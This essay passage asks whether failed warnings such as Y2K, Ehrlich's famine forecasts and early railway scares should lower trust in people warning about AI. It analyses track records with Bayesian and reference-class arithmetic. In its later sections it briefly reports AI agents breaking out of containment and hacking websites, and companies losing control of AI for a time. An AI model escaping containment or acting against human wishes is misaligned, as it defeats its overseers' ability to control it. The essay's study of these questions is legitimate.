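The committee's list of failures allows a nearly controlled comparison between systems that were upgraded and systems that were not. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade could not open its accounts. Lifts and air conditioning in government buildings in Kazakhstan also failed because upgrades had been skipped. The upgrades evidently corrected real faults, but going without them caused inconvenience rather than collapse.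 Surveys before the date change support this. More than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, but the public had noticed almost none of them.

The repairs also did some damage. Y2K work on a telephone company's software put so many errors into the government pages of Milwaukee's phone book that the company agreed to reprint them. Lamonts, a chain of 38 department stores, blamed its bankruptcy partly on the cost of preparing.

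The warning about chips was wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of them to fail. Tests in the last three months of 1999 lowered the expected rate to 0.001%. With 50 billion chips, the number of expected failures fell from at least a billion to half a million. Quiggin points out that critical equipment was unlikely to depend on the date, because changing a battery can reset a device's clock, so a device that needed the right date would already have failed.

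Y2K was therefore partly an averted warning and partly a false alarm. Bemer was right that two-digit programs could fail in 2000, and programmers corrected many of them in time. Repairs were most likely to have prevented serious harm in the large systems that handle payrolls, benefits and payments. Even Quiggin, in *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, agrees that fixing mission-critical systems was important. The prediction that hidden chips would bring down the economy was a false alarm, and much of the checking it prompted, which extended to microwave ovens, was wasted.

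Nobody knows how much of the money went to each of the two parts, because no government seriously compared the costs with the benefits. The people who did judge the spending had earlier positions to defend. The Senate committee that called it justified had spent nearly two years urging people to prepare, and Quiggin had made a forecast of his own.

Quiggin attributes the overspending mainly to incentives within organisations. A manager who recommended waiting for faults to appear would gain little from being right and take the blame if something broke. Recommending that everything be checked carried almost no risk, because a quiet New Year would look like proof that the checks had worked.

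### The Population Bomb

Ehrlich's book is easier to judge because it gave dates. He opened it by declaring that the battle to feed all of humanity was over, and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. Later editions extended the period to the 1980s.

| Claim in the book | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s (later, the 1970s and 1980s) | Famines killed a few million people over the two decades |
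| Nothing can prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate | It fell from about 13 deaths a year per 1,000 people to about 10 by the mid-1980s |
| India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 | India added about 165 million by then without mass starvation |

The worst famines of those decades were in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, and war or government policy did much to cause the last two. Ehrlich's 1970 forecast was even further off. It added up to one to two billion deaths in ten years, when the world had fewer than four billion people.

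Ehrlich was roughly right about population growth. At the growth rate of the late 1960s, the world's population would have doubled in about 35 years, and it actually doubled in a little over 40. But food supplies grew faster. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the food available per person rose from about 2,360 calories a day in the mid-1960s to about 2,800 in the late 1990s.

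New crop varieties account for much of that growth. Traditional wheat grows tall with plenty of fertiliser, then falls over under the weight of its grain. In Mexico, the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug developed short-stemmed wheat that stayed upright. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Short-stemmed rice from a research institute in the Philippines had a similar effect in much of Asia. The new plants needed fertiliser and reliable water, so farmers with neither gained much less.

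This warning is hard to count as averted, even though a danger existed and people acted, because the book can't have caused those harvests. Borlaug began work in Mexico in the 1940s, and the seed reached India two years before the book came out. Smaller families don't explain why the famines didn't happen either, because the population kept growing quickly through the 1970s. Earlier warnings about population probably did help persuade foundations and governments to pay for crop research, so warners as a group deserve some credit. But Ehrlich claimed that no programme could prevent the famines, when programmes already under way helped to prevent them.

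Paul and Anne Ehrlich wrote the book together, although only his name was on it, and they defended it in a 2009 essay, *The Population Bomb Revisited*. They argued that critics had treated its scenarios as predictions, when the text had presented them as stories to help people think about the future. They admitted that the timing in the scenarios was badly wrong, but they thought the book's most serious flaw was that it had been "much too optimistic about the future", because environmental problems such as climate change had turned out worse than they expected. Paul Ehrlich has also pointed to the hundreds of millions of people who still go hungry.

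The defence of the scenarios is fair, but the book flatly predicted on its first page that hundreds of millions would starve. The point about hunger is stronger than it looks, because undernutrition contributed to the deaths of millions of young children every year, and over two decades those deaths could add up to a number close to the book's. However, children were already dying this way in 1968, and death rates then fell, when the book had predicted they would rise. The famine warning was a false alarm in the sense used here, because the danger was far smaller than stated.

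### The bet on metals

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity makes resources more plentiful, offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

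The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the ten years, yet the prices of all five metals fell when adjusted for inflation. Tin fell from $8.72 to $3.88 a pound even without that adjustment. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The starting date helped Simon, because commodity prices had risen through the 1970s and were high in 1980. Tin also fell because an international agreement that had supported its price collapsed in 1985, which had little to do with population or ingenuity. In a 2010 article, the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in about six in ten of the ten-year periods going back to 1900. That figure is less reliable than it seems, because the periods overlap and there have been only about eleven separate decades since 1900.

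So the bet is weak evidence about whether resources generally become scarcer, and weaker evidence about famine. Metals can become more expensive during a building boom while people eat better. Ehrlich would have been wrong about the famines of the 1970s even if he had won. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on 15 environmental trends, such as global temperature. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, so the two sides no longer agreed on what would count as a failed warning.

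### Trains and electric wires

Lists of technology panics often include warnings about the railways. In one popular story, a Bavarian medical board warned in the 1830s that the speed of trains would give passengers a brain disease, and that even watching the trains was dangerous. Historians have searched for the board's report without finding it, and the story seems to have spread decades later. The science writer Dionysius Lardner is also often quoted as saying that passengers on fast trains would be unable to breathe, but the quotation seems to have no traceable source.

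Lardner did make a narrower claim about the Box Tunnel, a long downhill stretch of the planned line from London to Bristol. He calculated that a train whose brakes failed there would reach 120 miles an hour and suffocate its passengers. The line's engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, pointed out that Lardner had ignored friction and air resistance. This was a false alarm from an expert, but it concerned one tunnel, and Brunel answered it before the tunnel opened in 1841. The more ordinary fears were justified. A locomotive fatally injured the politician William Huskisson on the opening day of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830.

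Early warnings about electricity were mostly true. By the 1880s tangled wires hung above the streets of New York, and some carried alternating current at high voltage. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died among them in front of a crowd. Thomas Edison warned that the high-voltage system would keep killing people. He had a commercial motive, since his company sold a rival system, but the danger was real. The city cut down many of the wires, companies moved others underground, and safety codes later made household electricity much less dangerous.

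Experts warned that trains and wires could kill individual people, and they were right. Neither episode is a good example of experts predicting a catastrophe for society. A modern list can make both look like examples by combining a lost report, a doubtful quotation and a few alarming cartoons.

### Counting alleged false alarms

A few famous cases can't show how often warnings are right. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner tried to count the false warnings. They searched the literature on health and the environment, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction. Most of the cases came from a handful of books by critics of regulation and people who study false alarms.

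They then looked for the current scientific view of each case, starting with international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national agencies, then individual studies. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if a government had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. The table shows the number of cases in each of their categories.

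| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu vaccination |

The four false positives were a plan to plant extra maize in 1971 against a crop disease, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiated food, and the American campaign against swine flu in 1976. The flu campaign did the most harm. After a new strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the campaign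 over a rare nerve disease. The disease affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million of the rest.

Hansen and Tickner still don't think the decision was obviously wrong. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–1919, and every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. But officials could have taken the warning seriously without acting on it in the most drastic way. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, and two early studies had indicated that the virus was mild.

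The count of four out of 88 covers only mistaken regulation, so it leaves out false warnings that governments ignored and doesn't measure how good a record warners have. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and frightened many parents. It isn't in the count because no government restricted the vaccine, but an audience deciding whether to trust warners would certainly include it.

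The definition also counts a case as a false positive only when the evidence of safety is strong, so four is closer to a minimum than a best estimate. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false, which is probably too harsh, would give 15 false alarms and 28 real risks, with the other 45 cases undecided or hard to classify.

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) had presented the analysis of the 88 cases six years earlier. In a sharp response, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the idea of counting but argued that the criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox said the classification treated regulators' cautious upper limits as true values, ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, and the assumption that children swallow contaminated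 soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Some of the 28 risks classed as real could therefore be false positives.

Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that anyone could check it. They remain confident that real false positives are rare. They also conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored, but the chapter doesn't give enough support for this. Comparing the two rates would require counting ignored dangers by the same method.

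### Mazur's count

The sociologist Allan Mazur started from a better list, the case studies of public controversies over technology that Edward Lawless had published in 1977, when many of the controversies were unsettled. Using an existing list gave Mazur less opportunity to choose cases that suited a conclusion. In his book *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), he took 31 of the cases, dating from 1948 to 1971, and examined which warnings had held up after about 30 more years of research. According to Resources' review of the book, he judged that 18 were valid and 13 were not.

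That means 58% of the warnings were valid. With only 31 cases, this result is consistent with a true share anywhere between about 40% and 75%. Mazur also did not use all the available cases, since a project summary on Grantome mentions more than 40 case studies. Every case had become a public controversy, so the sample leaves out warnings that officials quietly acted on or that nobody noticed.

Mazur looked for features that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones at the start. The true warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group, and were more likely to appear alone than in the middle of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or sources had hyped were as likely to be valid as those that received routine coverage.

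These are averages, with important exceptions. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT came from a writer outside any research institution, and it closely followed other health scares. Mazur also found the signs in the same 31 cases he used to measure their success, so that success is weaker evidence than it seems. A fair test would apply the signs to new warnings.

The two studies sometimes disagree about the same event. In 1959 Americans learned that some cranberries contained traces of a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. The review of Mazur's book describes this alarm as false, while Hansen and Tickner classify it as undecided. Hansen and Tickner took seven of their 88 alleged false alarms partly or wholly from Mazur's book. They found that none of the seven was a false positive, and they judged two, mercury in fish and the flavouring MSG, to be real risks. The share of warnings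 judged false therefore depends heavily on who sets the standard of proof.

### What lists leave out

One of the 88 alleged overreactions is the destruction of the ozone layer, which Hansen and Tickner found in a book from 1994. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit the gases. The warning was still listed as a scare, although it was true and action prevented much worse damage.

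Most lists of failed panics make the opposite mistake and leave such cases out. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a factory inspector in Britain, reported the harm done by asbestos dust, but the country did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Neither warning appears in any of the comparisons described in the previous section.

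People who collect vindicated warnings leave out the false alarms. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* acknowledges that its first volume, published in 2001, included no false positives. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples but received none they considered suitable. The case studies in that volume were all dangers that governments had been slow to act on, so they can show how such delays happen but not what share of warnings deserve action.

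This effect can be strong. Suppose there have been 200 prominent warnings, half of them true. A writer on panics who remembers 40 of the false ones and 5 of the true ones will produce a list that is 89% false. A writer on ignored dangers with the opposite memory will produce one that is 89% true, and both may describe every case correctly. In general, the odds that a warning on a list is false are the odds among all warnings multiplied by how much more likely the writer was to include a false warning than a true one. That factor is eight for the first writer, but nobody knows it for real lists.

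Warnings that prevented a disaster are the easiest to overlook, because without the disaster they look like false alarms. Collections of vindicated warnings therefore contain many that people ignored, such as those about asbestos and lead, and few that prevented the harm they described.

A better count would need a list of warnings made before anyone knew the outcomes, and a rule for what counts as one warning. Y2K could count as one warning, either a false alarm or a warning of a problem that was averted. It could also count as two, one from Bemer about programs and one from later forecasters about chips, in which case one of the two came true.

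## Whether distrusting AI warners for others' failures is rational

Paul Ehrlich's mistakes about famine are evidence about Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk only if the two men share something that affects how often they are right. They worked on different subjects half a century apart, but they may share a way of reasoning or an incentive, and both reached the public through the press.

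### What warners may have in common

Recht (2026), who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, argues in *The Doom Franchise* that *The Population Bomb*, the 1970s computer simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*, and current forecasts of AI catastrophe all rely on the same method of reasoning. Forecasters extend an exponential curve until it reaches disaster, and charts and simulations then make the result look more objective than it is. If this method tends to mislead, Ehrlich's failure counts against everyone who uses it, just as one dam's failure would count against other dams designed with the same faulty formula.

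Ehrlich was roughly right about population growth but wrong about how much more food people could grow. Someone who warns about AI could similarly predict the growth of its abilities correctly but underestimate how well people will learn to control it. Ehrlich's record is therefore a much stronger reason to check what a forecast assumes about people's responses than to doubt the growth it predicts.

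Recht also argues that AI scenarios are "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what companies with trillions of dollars want to build. That is a serious criticism of the companies, but it weakens the comparison with Ehrlich. Nobody was spending money to cause the famines he predicted, and a forecast is more likely than usual to come true when companies are spending money to build what it describes.

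Incentives could also make warners on unrelated subjects err in the same direction. A safety researcher who wrongly calls an AI system dangerous can credit the precautions when nothing happens, as the managers who overspent on Y2K could, while one who wrongly calls it safe may share the blame for a disaster. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, presumes that AI safety researchers believe what they say, but a sincere person can still worry too much about the mistake that would hurt them more.

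The press may add another common factor by choosing which warners the public hears. Jones complains that journalists repeated the round numbers they heard in September 2026 and seldom asked for evidence. Suppose 35 of every 100 warnings are right, but mistaken ones are twice as likely to make the news because they are more frightening. Only 21% of the warnings in the news would then be right. The record of past warnings in the news would be a fair guide to the next one reported there, whatever its subject, but a poor guide to a warning in a research paper. But Mazur's study of old controversies found that hyped warnings held up as often as those with routine coverage, so the press may not favor mistaken warnings by much.

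### What sets AI warnings apart

The best argument against distrusting AI warners for others' failures is that the people, methods and hazards are all different. Paul Ehrlich's predictions of mass famine failed because short-stemmed wheat raised harvests, which has no bearing on whether engineers can control a machine more intelligent than they are. Early fears about trains and electricity, which are often compared to fears about AI, were about harm to individual people, so they are not failed predictions of extinction.

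Experts have also responded differently to AI than to some other scares. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, for fear that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists reassured the public that it was safe. Many AI researchers, by contrast, are worried. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the survey's finding that 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

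These answers show that concern is common among researchers, but not that they agree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe that include less than 0.01% from Yann LeCun, 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy. They do not all define catastrophe in the same way, but that can hardly explain a ten-thousandfold gap. Many researchers have also read the same few arguments, so they provide far fewer independent opinions than a headcount suggests.

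The people who speak up may also be more worried than the rest of the field. Before the speakers began, the audience at the Harvard event in the first of these papers answered a similar question and gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. They answered more than two years after the researchers, and the wording differed slightly, but much of the gap is probably because worried people chose to attend. A listener who met AI warners only at such events would think the typical estimate was about ten times the researchers' median.

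### Ten failures

The variance model from the dam example can show how much is at stake. Suppose a listener gives an untested AI warner 35% credibility and thinks that warners' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Ten other warners, who spoke about other dangers, have each had one warning tested. The listener should move the estimate toward their average result by the fraction

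t² ÷ [t² + (s² + e²)/10],

where t² is the variance between classes, s² the variance within them and e² the variance due to luck. The first two add up to 0.04, the square of 0.2, and all three to 0.2275. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, t² is 0.02 and the fraction is about 0.49. Ten failures put the average result 35 points below expectation, so trust in the AI warner falls by about 17 points.

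| Intraclass correlation | Trust if all ten failed | Trust if two of the ten were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 28% |
| 1 | 11% | 25% |

Someone who thinks warners about technology are much alike can halve their trust in the next one without prejudice, while someone who thinks they are only slightly alike should lower it by about five points. Nobody has measured the correlation, so the table can't show which of them is right.

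The last column shows how much trust depends on scoring the old warnings correctly. At a correlation of 0.5, finding that two of the ten were right restores 10 of the 17 lost points. Such corrections are plausible, since critics have listed the ozone layer as a scare and counted Y2K as a plain mistake. Trust also falls less if the ten failures repeat only three independent errors, dropping to 27% rather than 18% at the same correlation.

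The calculation also assumes that the ten cases were chosen at random. If warners had nothing in common and were right 35% of the time, ten randomly chosen warnings would all fail only about once in 74 tries. But a critic who searches through 200 old warnings for ten failures will find them whether or not warners are usually right, so such a list is hardly evidence.

A popular version of the argument uses a single case, saying that people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. One failure drawn at random would lower trust by 0.6 of a point at a correlation of 0.1 and by 3 points at 0.5. But everybody already knew that some scare had come to nothing, so an example chosen because it failed should lower their trust by almost nothing. People who warn about AI sometimes argue just as badly in the other direction, by citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal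 of atomic power in 1933, the day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. That story is a good answer only to someone who is certain that superhuman AI is impossible.

Listeners can also count the same failures twice. Most adults who give a new warning 35% credibility have already heard of Y2K, and their low starting figure may reflect it. A column that reminds them of Y2K gives them no new reason to lower that figure.

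### Which class the warning belongs to

A critic who compares AI warnings with predictions of the end of the world is comparing them with predictions that have all failed. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religion, makes this comparison with some care. It says that because such predictions have a poor record, any group that makes a new one should show how it differs and why the difference makes it credible. Climate scientists pass this test. A review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 found that all of them correctly projected warming, and ten projected a rate consistent with the one observed.

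The essay gives two reasons to distrust AI researchers' predictions. First, the researchers have no comparable data and have often promised too much. In 1973 James Lighthill reported to the British authorities that workers in the field were disappointed with 25 years of results, and Japan's Fifth Generation project spent $850 million on advanced computing before it ended in 1992 with little to show. Second, the researchers' predictions follow a religious story. Robert Geraci found the pattern of early Jewish and Christian prophecy in popular books on robotics, where people leave an alienating world, receive perfect new bodies and live forever in a virtual paradise.

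AI warnings do resemble earlier failed predictions, which could mean that hope and fear are shaping people's judgment. But the resemblance matters only if the new predictions share the cause of the earlier errors. Preachers who set dates for the end of the world took them from scripture, and their failures show that scripture is a poor source of dates. An AI researcher who extends a trend in test scores may also be wrong, but for a different reason. The student reasonably combines 95% confidence in the parallel with uncertainty about how much it should lower the warners' credibility.

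A class of warnings based on plot can also be defined to include successes. An Aztec who warned in 1519 that a more powerful newcomer might arrive and destroy their society would have been right. Recht's class of extended exponentials has the same problem, because it includes the climate models that did well.

A reference class is useful only if there is a reason to expect its members to be right about equally often, and that reason also applies to the new case. Whoever chooses the class should do so before looking at its record. If two classes seem equally apt, a listener can average their success rates. For example, if one kind of warning has been right 5% of the time and another 58%, which was Mazur's figure for public controversies over technology, the average is about 32%. The choice of class can therefore matter more than anything in the table of ten failures.

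### The record that nobody could keep

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, no one would have been left to record it. Suppose ten past warnings of extinction had each had a 35% chance of coming true. Humanity would have had only about a 1 in 74 chance of surviving all ten, but the survivors would look back on ten failed warnings, just as they would if every warning had been nonsense. Some people conclude that the unbroken run of failures is no evidence of how accurate such warnings are.

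Survival can be evidence even when the survivor couldn't have observed the alternative. A prisoner who is still alive after ten marksmen have fired has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from their own survival. Smaller disasters provide indirect evidence, because even one that kills a tenth of humanity leaves plenty of witnesses. If dangers large enough to end the species were common, we would expect history to contain many of these smaller disasters, but it contains few.

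The argument also applies to very little of the record that critics use. If Ehrlich had been right, billions of people would still have survived, and the same goes for Y2K. Mueller includes the diplomat Joseph Grew, who thought a future war with the Soviet Union was as certain as anything in this world, but many people would probably have survived that too. Where the argument does apply, it can only cancel a discount. A listener who fully accepts it returns to 35% but gains no reason to go higher.

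### When listeners can look for themselves

The record of warners as a group matters less once listeners can inspect evidence about the warning itself. Suppose a listener finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong. Someone who had given the warning a 35% chance of being right should now give it 92%, and someone whom ten failures had lowered to 18% should now give it 81%. If the evidence points equally strongly the other way, they should be at about 3% and 1%. Either way, the gap between them narrows from 17 points to at most 10.

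Some of the evidence about AI is now public. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago most sceptics in the field, himself included, said there would be many warning signs before AI could threaten the world, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that these signs had appeared and that sceptics should stop inventing new ones. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

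Signs that sceptics chose in advance are better evidence than signs that warners pick afterwards, though Aaronson is recalling a common attitude, not a written test. The mathematics shows how capable AI has become, and the escapes show that companies can lose control of it for a time. This evidence is strong for some steps in the warners' argument but much weaker for the last one, that an AI would try to kill everyone and succeed.

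A sceptic can also argue from the evidence. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that AI has made extraordinary advances in mathematics but doubts that it can improve itself without human help until it surpasses people in every respect. He says existing systems can rewrite parts of their own software, but only toward goals that people have set. He compares this with biology, where scientists can make many components of a cell but, after seventy years of trying, can't assemble them into one that lives and reproduces. His argument about self-improvement doesn't depend on Ehrlich's 1968 warning, and readers can examine each step. Klainerman may be wrong, and people could build a dangerous AI even if it never improved itself unaided.

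Most people have neither the time nor the training to examine the evidence for a warning, and companies keep much of it private. They can reasonably rely on the track record of warners as a group instead, just as the town relied on what it knew of dam engineers because it could not inspect the gates. A journalist or an official whose job is to examine the evidence has less excuse for relying on that record.

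### The same discount for failed reassurances

Anyone who trusts AI warners less because other people's warnings failed should also trust those who offer reassurance less when other people's reassurances fail. Some reassurances rested on predictions that AI would not soon reach a particular ability, and the dates for several of those predictions have passed.

A confident reassurance can fail much more clearly than a cautious warning. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) estimated when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening so soon, and experts in the relevant field had given 8.6%. The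 superforecasters did worse on this question than someone who had given even odds, by a ratio of about 22 to 1. If humanity survives a decade, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance will have done worse than someone certain of survival by a ratio of only 10 to 9.

AI researchers have made similar mistakes. In December 2024, more than a thousand of them estimated when AI would solve a mathematical problem like those of the Millennium Prize, and their median answer was about 2054. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The survey appears in Todd's (2026) review of recent forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd also recalls that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict this progress, in July 2025, and that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

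Critics of AI warners have to explain these errors, but the errors also weaken the case made by the warners' defenders. Defenders like to quote AI researchers' median estimate of a 5% chance that AI will end the human race, but the forecasts that were wrong by almost three decades came from the same profession. If researchers can't predict what AI will do in two years, nobody should rely heavily on their extinction estimate, whether it seems too high or too low.

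Ball applies the discount to people who work in AI, arguing that most of their predictions have been wrong. Todd's review suggests otherwise for the 18 months before October 2026. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public expected much slower progress than occurred. But Todd had forecast rapid progress himself, so his review covered his own predictions as well as others', and optimistic forecasts look better in a period of fast progress. People in AI look much worse over a longer period, which would include the promises that disappointed Lighthill.

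Forecasts about a technology's abilities or profits are also only indirect evidence about its dangers. danluu notes in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Zitron, a prominent sceptic, described Meta in November 2024 as a kind of dying company. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion. This fairly counts against Zitron's judgment of technology companies, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is safe. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers likewise had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risks to humanity's survival.

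Treating warnings and reassurances consistently still matters in practice. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, then hears a warning that would double the odds and a reassurance that would halve them. Taking both at face value leaves the estimate at 10%, and so does ignoring both. Ignoring only the warning lowers it to about 5%, and ignoring only the reassurance raises it to about 18%. A person who remembers only one side's failures will drift toward a conclusion the evidence doesn't support.

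### Less trust in the speaker, or less danger?

Losing trust in a warner is different from learning that the danger is small. Suppose a listener already gave the danger a 10% chance for other reasons, and a trusted warner would raise that to 35%. If ten failed warnings by other people make the listener trust this warner less, the warning might raise the estimate only to 18%. If they made the warning worthless as evidence, the estimate would stay at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if warners are more likely to warn of a danger when it isn't real than when it is, or if the earlier failures are evidence about the danger itself. Ehrlich's failed famine predictions are evidence about food supply, but they provide almost no evidence about the danger from AI.

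### When each side is right

A large discount is reasonable for a listener who can't judge the evidence, has a sample of past warnings not selected by outcome, and has good reason to think the new warner makes the same kind of mistake. These conditions are hard to meet using Ehrlich's warnings or those about Y2K. Shared incentives and press coverage might justify a correlation of about 0.1 across such different subjects, which would lower trust in an AI warner by about five points, or less if the listener had already taken the old cases into account.

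The conditions are much easier to meet within the field of AI. Wennerberg reports that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted that, on the current path, an AI able to match the work of an AI company's researchers would arrive in 2027. If it doesn't, people whose warnings depend on the same forecasting model should lose a good deal of trust, and those who reached similar conclusions in other ways should lose less.

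Being cautious about each new AI system is different from predicting that it will cause a disaster. A warner who gave each of ten releases a 2% chance of catastrophe would expect all ten to pass safely 82% of the time. Even so, critics sometimes say that AI warners' predictions have already failed. In late 2024 the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the predictions because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. Critics have a stronger case when they point to policy proposals. One from 2023 would have put strict safety requirements on systems no larger than some that companies had already released without disaster. Although it was not a failed prediction, it is fair evidence about its authors' judgment.

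Warners who give near dates and clear odds will gradually earn their own track records, and people should then judge them by those instead of by the record of warners as a class. According to Wennerberg, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave perhaps a 20% chance that, within a year, AI acting against human wishes would leave an ordinary person dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting chaos. If nothing of the kind has happened by November 2027, the evidence will favour someone who had ruled it out over Shlegeris by only 5 to 4. If he gave the same odds every year and five years passed without such an event, the ratio would be about 3 to 1.
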